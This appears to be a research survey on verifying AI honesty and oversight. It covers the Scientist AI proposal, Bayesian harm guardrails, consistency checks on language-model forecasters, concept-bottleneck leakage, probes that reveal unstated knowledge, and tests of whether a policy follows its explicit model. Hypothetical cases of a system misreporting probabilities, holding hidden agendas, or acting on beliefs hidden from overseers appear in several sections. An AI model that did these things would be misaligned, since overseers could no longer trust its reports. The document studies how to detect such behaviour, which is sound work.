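| 20% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
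| 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The inference machine should answer 0.70 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.17.

People could read the theories in this table but not the inference machine that does the averaging. Bengio and colleagues expected the machine's quick answers to remain largely uninterpretable, much as a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water cannot explain her snap judgement of where a splash will land. A user could ask the system for increasingly detailed explanations. But unlike MYCIN, which printed the rule it was using when a doctor asked for it, this system would use one network to write the theories and another to produce the number.

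Bengio and colleagues based their case for the system's honesty on the difference between "X is true" and "someone wrote X". A language model learns to predict what people write, including their lies and mistakes. The Scientist AI would treat the truth of X as a latent variable and the written claim as evidence that might have other causes, such as the author's motives. It could then be nearly certain that an operator will call a bridge safe and still assign a high probability to the bridge having a fault. Bengio and colleagues offered this as their answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It helps only if the variable labelled "X is true" tracks the truth rather than what a well-informed person would write. They expected the preference for short causal theories to distinguish the two, but they did not prove it.

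They also argued that the system would be unlikely to acquire hidden goals. Its training would depend on a fixed dataset and not on its effects in the world, and it would keep no memory between questions. Each question would have one correct probability, so the system would not be free to pick an answer that served a purpose. A theory with a hidden agenda would also be longer and so have a lower prior probability, with ten extra bits reducing it by a factor of 1,024.

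This argument about length works for the written theories, but the inference machine is a network of weights, which nobody writes out in bits that the prior can penalise. For the network, Bengio and colleagues argued instead that computing power is limited, so using some of it for scheming would make predictions worse elsewhere. That pressure should weaken as computing power grows, yet they also said that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing its answers closer to the one correct probability. They acknowledged that real training stops short of that point. The correct probability is also undefined when a question assumes something impossible, so they proposed rejecting such questions. They called for more research on hidden agendas.

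In 2025 the Scientist AI was still a plan. Researchers had tried its training methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a small network to generate. As a first step, Bengio and colleagues proposed fine-tuning an existing language model to act as a guardrail, which blocks an action when the predicted harm is too high.

### Assuming the worst plausible theory

Averaging can hide a danger when the theory that predicts it has little weight. In the bridge example, the theory that predicts a 0.90 chance of a fault adds only 0.045 to the average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for an estimate that would not fall below the true probability of harm even if the true theory had only a minority of the weight.

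The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product as its estimate. For the bridge, the products are 0.056, 0.068 and 0.045, so the estimate is 0.27, the prediction of the theory whose product is 0.068. Once there is enough data, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the proof does not show how much data is enough.

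The other result allows the source to change over time, as it does when an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail works as follows:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It uses the highest harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

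Misleading data can make the true theory look improbable, but not often. If the true theory has prior probability p, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δp is at most δ. The combined probability in step 2 is never more than 1, so if α is below δp, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the highest prediction from any listed theory is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

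For the bridge, α = 0.1 removes the third theory and gives an estimate of 0.27, while α = 0.04 keeps all three and gives 0.90. If the theories had equal priors, the guarantee would hold with probability at least 0.70 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A more certain guarantee therefore requires a much higher estimate. A system that reported 0.90 as its own probability of a fault would fail the output match test, since its theories imply 0.17. It would have to present 0.90 as an upper limit.

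Both results require the true theory to be among the candidates. They also leave a version of the diamond problem unsolved. If one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm, no amount of data can favour either one as long as the records are correct. A small enough α keeps both on the list, so the guardrail can still block an action if the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful. If the guardrail averaged the theories' predictions instead, that theory would get only its share of the weight.

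### Ten levers and a bomb

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns counts as a theory. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that pay, with random noise added to each pull. The agent learns about the pattern from its payouts, but if a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

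One guardrail used the true pattern, which a real guardrail would not know. It almost eliminated explosions when it allowed only a very small risk per pull, but not when it allowed a risk of 0.1. A limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk over many actions. If every pull carried a risk of 0.1, the machine would explode in 93% of 25-pull games.

A guardrail that averaged over the theories prevented every explosion at strict thresholds and allowed many at looser ones. The guardrail with the adjustable list refused nearly everything when α was close to 0 and little when α was close to 1. For moderate values, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a large α, it usually underestimated the harm of actions whose true risk was 0.5. This worst-case method therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this game, though it has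 a guarantee that averaging lacks.

There are only 1,024 patterns, so a computer can work out the posterior by listing them all. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a guardrail whose posterior comes from a neural network. Bengio and colleagues listed that case among their open problems, and asked how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors.

### Who computes the posterior?

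Checking whether the inference machine's answer matches its theories requires knowing what those theories imply. This is easy for the original bridge model, because the fault and the alarm have only four possible combinations, and listing them is enough to get 0.27.

Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. With 100 variables, a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years. Often the computer can avoid checking every combination. If each variable depends only on the one before it, the computer can sum out one variable at a time and finish after a few hundred operations. In a densely connected network, though, summing out one variable can link many others, and the intermediate tables can become as unmanageable as the full list of combinations.

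No shortcut is likely to work for every network. For example, a network might describe 100 switches, each on with probability 0.5, and a lamp that lights only if the switches meet a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". Anyone can read this model. The probability that the lamp is lit equals the number of settings that meet every condition, divided by 2^100. Computing it would reveal whether any such setting exists. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* discusses the original results, which Cooper published in 1990 for exact inference and Dagum and Luby in 1993 for approximation.

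A checker only needs the posterior to within some tolerance. But according to *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, even guaranteeing an absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and the lamp shows why doing any better is hard. Suppose someone had a method whose error was always below 0.5, and used it to estimate how likely switch 1 is to be on, given that the lamp is lit. If every working setting has switch 1 on, the true answer is 1, so the estimate must be above 0.5. If every working setting has it off, the estimate must be below 0.5. If both kinds exist, either choice is fine. So one could set switch 1 according to the estimate, repeat this for the other 99 switches while keeping the earlier ones fixed, and end up with a working setting if there is one.

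These results concern the worst case, and real networks often have structure that makes inference easier. Designers could restrict a world model to forms that allow fast exact inference, although this might rule out the more accurate theories. Some answers are easier to check than to find. For example, someone who has found a setting that lights the lamp can show it to others, who can quickly confirm that it works. A posterior can be much harder to check. Proving that it is 0.27 requires establishing what share of a huge number of settings meets the conditions, and nobody knows a way to give short proofs of all such claims.

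Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can play the game perfectly. They hoped that a world model could likewise be short and easy to learn. People might then read the whole model and still be unable to work out the answers it implies.

### An error that nobody has measured

The Scientist AI would rely on amortised inference, which means using a lot of computation once to train a network that can then approximate posterior probabilities quickly. A checker could easily confirm that the system released the network's answer unaltered. But measuring the answer's error would require the exact posterior, and the designers would be using the network to avoid computing it.

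Bengio divided the possible errors into three kinds. The network might include theories it should have ruled out, which would mostly make a guardrail too cautious. It might have the right theories with slightly wrong probabilities, which more training could correct. He was most worried that it might miss a plausible theory altogether. Suppose two theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and predict harm with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90. The correct probability of harm, averaged over both, is about 0.37. A network that had missed the second theory would output 0.01. Sampling more theories wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the network would hardly ever generate the one it had missed.

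Bengio suggested using a second, more exploratory generator to look for missing theories, and making sure the system considered every theory in the scientific literature. The system would then miss only theories that people had also missed. This would be a useful safeguard, but weakest where the system has knowledge its checkers lack, which is where they most need to trust its answers.

In the 2025 plan, the system may need the inference machine's own estimates to decide how well a theory explains the data. If the machine handles a correct theory badly, that theory can lose weight in the world model. A checker who compared the machine's answer with the theories would then be using a standard already affected by the machine's errors.

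### Checking by simulation

A checker who cannot compute the posterior can estimate it by simulation. For the bridge, she would simulate bridges from the model, keep those whose alarm sounds, and calculate the fraction of them that have faults. To estimate 0.27 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, she would need about 7,500 bridges whose alarm sounds. The alarm sounds on only 6.7% of bridges, so she would have to simulate about 113,000. If the question instead specified 30 independent observations, each with a probability of 0.5, only about one simulation in a billion would match them all.

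Rare events are also a problem. A bridge whose alarm stays silent has a fault with probability of about 0.002, so a sample of 1,000 such bridges has a 12% chance of containing no faults. Estimating this probability to within a tenth of its value would take about 180,000 silent bridges. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) showed that nobody can always tell in advance how many samples will be enough. The required number is finite only if the event is possible, and determining whether it is possible is NP-hard.

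Error bars also reflect only the random error from sampling. If the samples come from a network that has missed a theory, drawing more of them will narrow the range around the wrong answer.

Simulation-based calibration, a method statisticians use to test inference programs, does not require knowing any posterior. Suppose the latent variable is the depth of a crack. The tester draws a depth from the prior, simulates sensor readings for that depth, and gives only the readings to the program. The program returns, say, 99 samples from its estimate of the posterior. The tester notes where the true depth ranks among them and repeats the process thousands of times. If the program is correct, the true depth is equally likely to land in each of the 100 possible positions. If it lands at the extremes too often, the program is overconfident.

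The test is good at exposing systematic errors, but a program that ignores the readings and always samples from the prior also passes, because the true depth came from the prior too. The monitor that answers 0.02 for every bridge would pass in the same way. The test can also miss an error that affects only unusual readings. If a certain combination of readings occurs once in a million simulations, a test with 10,000 simulations has about a 1% chance of including it. Testing that combination more often would require sampling crack depths given those readings, which is the original inference problem.

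### Checking answers against one another

The laws of probability limit which answers to related questions can be correct together. If a system gives a probability of 0.5 that a bridge has a fault and 0.6 that it doesn't, at least one answer must be wrong, because the two must sum to 1. A checker can detect this error without inspecting the bridge or computing a posterior.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such checks to eight language models. They took 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 generated by a language model from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They combined these into sets of related questions and asked the models each question separately. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets. The score for each set was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting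 against the model's probabilities. A set failed if it was at least as inconsistent as answering 0.5 and 0.6 to a question and its negation.

The table shows five of the checks. In each pair, the first figure is for questions from the websites and the second is for questions from the news. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A positive correlation means models with less consistent answers also made worse forecasts.

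| Check | Requirement | Failure rate | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A leaves P(A) unchanged | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) equals the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

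Among these models, consistency on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but consistency on the negation check did not predict it reliably. Part of the correlation may exist because better models do better at everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy one check, the model improved on that check but did not reliably improve on the others or make better forecasts. They also noted that a forecaster could pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks by answering 50% to everything. By the same arithmetic, that forecaster would pass seven of the ten checks, including the "and" check, but would fail the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

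Newer models still give incoherent answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 such questions for each of 100 cases, each in a separate session. A linear program found the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. In one example, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.

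The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to forecast better (a rank correlation of 0.91), although the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its answers became less coherent when the prompt included a news headline or a remark that the user felt optimistic. The incoherence almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions at once. A checker should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, which would suit the Scientist AI because it would keep no memory between sessions.

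Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit also equals the smallest value d for which moving each answer by at most d would make the whole set coherent. The posteriors of any single model M are coherent, so at least one answer must differ from P_M(y | x) by d or more, whatever M is. This is useful for checking honesty because, if the profit is 0.199, a checker knows that some answer is wrong by at least that much without computing a posterior. But d is only a lower limit on the largest error, so a profit of zero does not show that the answers are right.

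Systems that produce probabilities directly can also give inconsistent ones. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text and so is closer to the inference machine than a chatbot is. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked separately whether each label was correct and whether it was incorrect. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Over the 480 pairs, Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Those of the language model Qwen3.8-27B were off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from its next-word predictions and by 0.122 when it stated them. Jev's error was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

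A model that passes one kind of check may still fail others. Across 50 English items in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But on 96 items that tested whether its estimates moved steadily in one direction as a dose increased, the estimates went the wrong way 33.3% of the time.

### Coherent answers that do not match the model

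A system can pass every coherence check and still misreport what its model implies. The table compares the posteriors of the original bridge model M with the answers of an imaginary system that plays down the alarm.

| Question | What M implies | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a fault? | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| How likely is an alarm? | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| How likely are a fault and an alarm together? | 0.018 | 0.00335 |
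| How likely is a fault after an alarm? | 0.269 | 0.050 |
| How likely is no fault after an alarm? | 0.731 | 0.950 |
| How likely is a fault after a silence? | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The system's answer of 0.050 after an alarm fails the output match test, even though its answers satisfy all the laws of probability. Its two answers about bridges with alarms add up to 1, and 0.067 × 0.050 = 0.00335. If 6.7% of bridges have a 0.050 chance of a fault and the other 93.3% have a 0.018 chance, the overall chance is 0.020, as it should be. No trader could profit with certainty from these answers.

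Asking the system how often the alarm sounds when there is a fault would expose the wrong answer. To remain coherent, the system would have to say 0.00335/0.020, or about 0.17, but anyone can see that M contains 0.9. If it said 0.9, its answers would contradict one another. In a model this small, a system that reports all the stored numbers correctly and is fully coherent must answer 0.27 to the earlier question.

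The same reasoning holds for a large model in principle, because the stored numbers determine every posterior. But the checker would have to show that all the answers are coherent together, and the number of possible outcomes grows too quickly for that. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, one day of returns has four possible outcomes, four days have 256, and thirty days would have about 10^18. A checker can test only a small share of the relations between the answers, so a system could pass those tests and still have an error in a long chain of inferences that nobody has tested.

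## Results up to 2026 on beliefs held outside the explicit model

All of these checks compare a system's answers either with its explicit model or with each other. They would miss the vibration component in the bridge example, which answers no questions and routes the repair robots using information that M lacks. Researchers have looked for such information in several kinds of neural network, including some whose designers tried to make every prediction depend only on human-readable concepts.

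### Predicting through named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks with two parts. The first part turns an input, such as a knee X-ray, into scores for named concepts, such as whether bone spurs are present. The second part predicts how severe the arthritis is from those scores alone. The scores act as a small explicit belief state. A doctor can read them, or correct one and see how the prediction changes.

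Developers can train the two parts independently, with the second part learning from the true concept labels, or in sequence, with the second part learning from the first part's scores. They can also train both parts jointly to reduce errors in the concepts and the final prediction.

The design fails if the scores carry information that their labels do not describe, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network scores the concept "the alarm is on", and its second part uses that score to decide whether to close the bridge. The network might learn to give 0.91 when the deck is also shaking badly and 0.99 when it is not, and the second part might learn to close the bridge only at 0.91. A person would read both scores as "on". The score would then carry a belief about vibration that no label mentions, much as the order of conditions in MYCIN's rules carried beliefs that no rule stated.

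In 2021, two groups showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained networks to grade knee X-rays through a single concept instead of the usual ten. A predictor given the true value of the tenth concept had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained network, which was supposed to use only its own estimate of that concept, had an error of 0.44. Its error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so the single score carried nearly as much information as all ten. The independently trained network had an error of 0.79 with the tenth concept alone, because its second part never had a chance to learn a hidden code.

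Concept scores can carry extra information even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained the first part of the network on the concepts alone, froze it, and then trained the second part to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true concept values would allow only chance accuracy, 50%, but the network reached 69%. A score for "is 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it carries information about the image's shape even when the digit is not a four.

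Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of this detail but does not reliably solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for unrounded scores: if a network's internal representation separates the classes with straight boundaries, random concepts will very probably preserve that separation once their number grows in proportion to the representation's dimensions. A world model with thousands of variables could carry a lot of leaked information.

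### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a concept score reveals about the final label than the true concept does:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Here c_i is the true concept, ĉ_i is the network's score for it, and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I(ĉ_i; y) is how much learning the score reduces that uncertainty. If the score for "the alarm is on" leaks nothing about vibration or anything else relevant, the result is 0.

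Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that both scored 1.000 on concept accuracy and task accuracy for the same images. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. The first network did as well as a predictor trained on the true values, but the second network's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower than that predictor's. The part of the second network that predicts the task from the concept scores had learned to use information in them other than the concepts.

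A low leakage figure can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an energy-based version. The second figure is low because the energy-based model predicts the label from the image without using its concepts. Its concept scores could therefore be free of leakage and still not show how it reached its answer.

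In the most thorough audit so far, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used the standard test for these networks, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained classifiers on human annotations of each photograph, such as wing colour. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while published accuracies for popular concept-based networks exceed 70%. The annotations contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict limit on the accuracy possible from the concepts alone, but the networks were clearly using much more than the concepts.

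Some of the extra information bypassed the readable scores. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a readable score, and the part that makes the final prediction uses the whole list. When Saralajew and colleagues trained such a model on the annotations for individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of the birds. A classifier given only the model's readable scores identified 52.2%.

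The rest was inside the scores. In a further experiment, Saralajew and colleagues built networks in which nothing could bypass the scores. When each score could draw on the whole photograph, a classifier could identify 72% of the birds from the scores. When each score could draw on only one small patch, this fell to 43%. Even then, a score did not always measure the feature it was labelled with. The usual training labels are the same for every bird of a species, and networks trained on them mostly used the head to judge concepts about the body, wings and tail. A score labelled "red wing" could therefore mean "belongs to a species that usually has red wings". That would be right for most birds but wrong for those that differ from their species, which a checker would most want to know about.

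Developers can penalise leakage during training. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) deliberately left some relevant features out of the concept list. They measured the percentage of uncertainty about those features that the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares the results for standard networks and networks trained under their strongest penalty.

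| Images | Leakage, standard → penalised | Task accuracy, standard → penalised |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5 → 17.6 | 73.8 → 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 → 2.4 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 → 0.7 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

The penalty eliminated the measured leakage only on the two sets of simple scenes, and accuracy there collapsed. That is expected if the concepts do not determine the answer and the network had been relying on the leak. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the leakage remained. Milder penalties can have little effect on accuracy or even improve it. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report lower leakage with a related method, and the accuracy of one jointly trained bird classifier rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. But reducing leakage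 is not enough to make honesty checkable, because the remaining leakage may still carry the belief that matters.

### When a correct correction does harm

Some researchers think the field should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that people can rarely list every concept a task needs. For example, a network with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about them gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such leakage benign if the network still responds properly when people correct its concepts, and argues that developers can encourage this by training the network to be accurate after someone has corrected all of them.

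This is a good argument about usefulness but a weaker one about honesty, because even benign leakage affects the answer without appearing in the readable layer. A network with too few concepts and no leakage would identify fewer reptiles, but a checker could trace each mistake to the network's printed concepts.

Benign leakage is also hard to guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga gave two conditions for it: the network keeps all the information relevant to the task, and it stores what it knows about each concept in the part of the layer that a correction changes. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these conditions are not enough. Even if a network comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first condition and meets the second exactly, correcting its concepts can increase its expected error by any amount.

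In the bridge network with the hidden code, a true correction can do harm. An engineer who can hear the alarm changes the score for "the alarm is on" from 0.91 to 1. The second part of the network has learned that scores near 1 mean a steady deck, so it opens the bridge.

People will usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues found that training a network to be accurate after a full set of corrections did not reliably stop partial corrections from making its predictions worse. Adding a penalty for each correction that did so reduced the problem substantially.

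### What language models know and do not say

Ordinary language models have no layer of named concepts, so researchers have to find another way to compare what a model holds with what it says. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this for factual knowledge. They asked three models with seven to nine billion weights about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. The experiment had four steps:

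1. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, with some randomness, to produce a list of plausible answers. If the correct answer was missing, the researchers added it.
2. Another language model marked each answer on the list as right or wrong.
3. The researchers scored every answer using only the model's visible behaviour. They used the probability that it would generate the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.
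4. They scored every answer again with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They had trained the probe on other questions.

Under each method, the model's knowledge was the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scored higher. One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. The model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer put three pairs in the right order, asking the model whether each answer was true put five in the right order, and the probe put all eight in the right order.

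On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best visible measure, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe's benefit was limited because it could not choose correct answers that were missing from the models' attempts. Using it to choose each model's best answer raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the missing correct answers were added to the lists.

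Such a gap is not enough to show dishonesty. If Gemma believes that Volvo made the bus, then answering "BMW" breaks the rule in *Truthful AI* that a system should assert only what it believes. But the probe reads Gemma's activity after Gemma has been shown a candidate answer, so it tests something closer to recognition than to recall. A person who cannot recall a name and guesses wrong has not lied, even if they would have recognized the right name, although they should have said that they were guessing. Gemma also had nothing to gain from giving the wrong answer.

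The probe also shows only that a separate classifier can extract the information, not that Gemma uses it. Under the criteria in *Truthful AI*, a belief must help explain what the system does. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to hide a belief about the user's sex, and that belief met this requirement because it affected the model's French translations. When a system's answer differs from what a probe finds, the difference is much stronger evidence of dishonesty if the information missing from the answer shows up in the system's other behaviour, or if the difference appears only when the truth would disadvantage the system.

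Evidence is mixed on whether the gap will close as models improve. *LUMOS* (2026) compared probes with answers on facts from the models' training data. Probes ranked well ahead of answers in models with 7 billion weights, less far ahead at 13 billion, and behind at 32 billion. These are rankings among different kinds of measure, so they don't show how large the gap is at each scale. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a study by Calderon and colleagues that found the most advanced models are limited by recall, not by what they have stored.

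Probes may also succeed partly because of cues available to anyone, such as how obscure a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reveals more about the correctness of its answers than an outside model could work out. It found an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, only in cases of disagreement, and none for mathematical reasoning. A checker with access to a network's activity would therefore learn something extra about its factual beliefs, but perhaps not much.

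### Belief states nobody asked for

A network trained only to predict what comes next can also learn to track hidden causes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in settings simple enough that they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe.

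They explained the theory with one of their processes, which repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment can use Bayes' rule to infer the process's position in the cycle, which is a latent variable. Suppose the first digit is a 1. The observer had a 1/3 chance of starting at the fixed 1, and a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of starting at the random digit and seeing a 1. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so the observer should give a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. The table continues the calculation.

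| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

An observer who has seen "1, 0" and one who has seen "0, 1" make the same prediction about the next digit but hold different beliefs about the cycle. A predictor needs to distinguish the two cases only to predict the digits after that.

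For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in the output of a different process, which had three hidden states and three symbols. The network saw only the symbols. The researchers then calculated the correct posterior over the hidden states for every input and looked for a linear formula that would recover it from 64 numbers in the network's final layer. When plotted, the correct posteriors form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The posteriors recovered from the network formed nearly the same picture.

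A flexible enough formula might produce a fractal from any data, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the formula to 20% of the inputs, and it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which posterior belonged to which input, the pattern disappeared. The pattern was also absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

They then used a process with 36 possible belief states. Many of these lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network that stored only that prediction would merge them. Distances between the network's internal states closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). In this case they found the beliefs only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

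By the same logic, a network that learns to predict a bridge's sensor readings might also represent the probability of a fault, even if its designers never gave it a variable for faults. The experiments don't provide a way to read that probability. Shai and colleagues could find their formula because they already knew the correct posterior for every input. Nobody knows the correct posteriors for a large network and a question such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

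### Why a capable agent must have a model

*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that act. It proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it can pursue a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, including goals that take several steps, and its performance on them stays within a set margin of the best possible (a regret bound). This holds even if nobody gave the agent a model or trained it to make predictions. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, contains the information needed to simulate the environment. Someone who can set the agent's goals and watch what it does can recover that information.

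A made-up example shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a maintenance agent can wait at depot A or depot B while the alarm sounds on 100 bridges. Its goal is to be at depot A if at most k of the bridges turn out to have faults, and at depot B if more than k do. It has to choose before anyone inspects the bridges. If k is 5, a capable agent goes to depot B, because about 27 of the 100 will have faults, as M correctly predicts. If k is 60, it goes to depot A. An observer can repeat this with different values of k to find where the agent switches depots. An agent that always makes the better choice switches at about 27, which shows that it puts the probability of a fault after an alarm at about 0.27, even though it has never stated that number and may not be able to.

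The agent does not have to be perfect. If its chance of success is always at least 80% of the best available, it can go to the wrong depot only when the two options are nearly equally good. For 100 bridges, the switch must then come between 26 and 28. Longer trials or a better agent would reveal the probability more precisely.

The theorem does not cover a system that can do only one job, which might manage with a few fixed reactions. It does not show that the model is stored in one place or in a form that anyone could read, and it guarantees nothing about matters that do not affect any of the goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as when a crack is hidden.

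In a design that pairs an explicit model M with a learned policy, the designers write or train M, and people audit it. If the policy becomes good enough at achieving many goals, it contains a model of its own, and the theorem does not guarantee that the two models agree. The system's answers come from M but its actions come from the policy, so every answer could pass the output match test even if M had no influence on what the system did.

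The policy and M can disagree without any deception. The policy may have seen more data than the people who wrote M, or M may be right and the policy badly trained. Suppose the observer repeats the depot exercise with bridges whose decks are shaking, and the agent switches at about 90 while M still implies 27. Inspections could then show which figure is closer to the truth. If it is 90, the designers know that M lacks something and roughly how much difference it makes.

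### Changing the prior to see what decides

A more direct test is to change a number in M and see whether the system behaves differently. Suppose the repair robots should leave the span when the probability of a fault is above 0.5. After an alarm, M implies a probability of 0.27, so they should stay. The checker then raises M's prior from 0.02 to 0.2 and keeps its other two numbers the same. The probability of a fault after an alarm becomes (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82.

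The robots should now leave. If they stay, something other than M is determining where they go, or at least outweighing M. The system's answers about the bridge would not reveal this, because they would match M both before the change (0.27) and after it (0.82).

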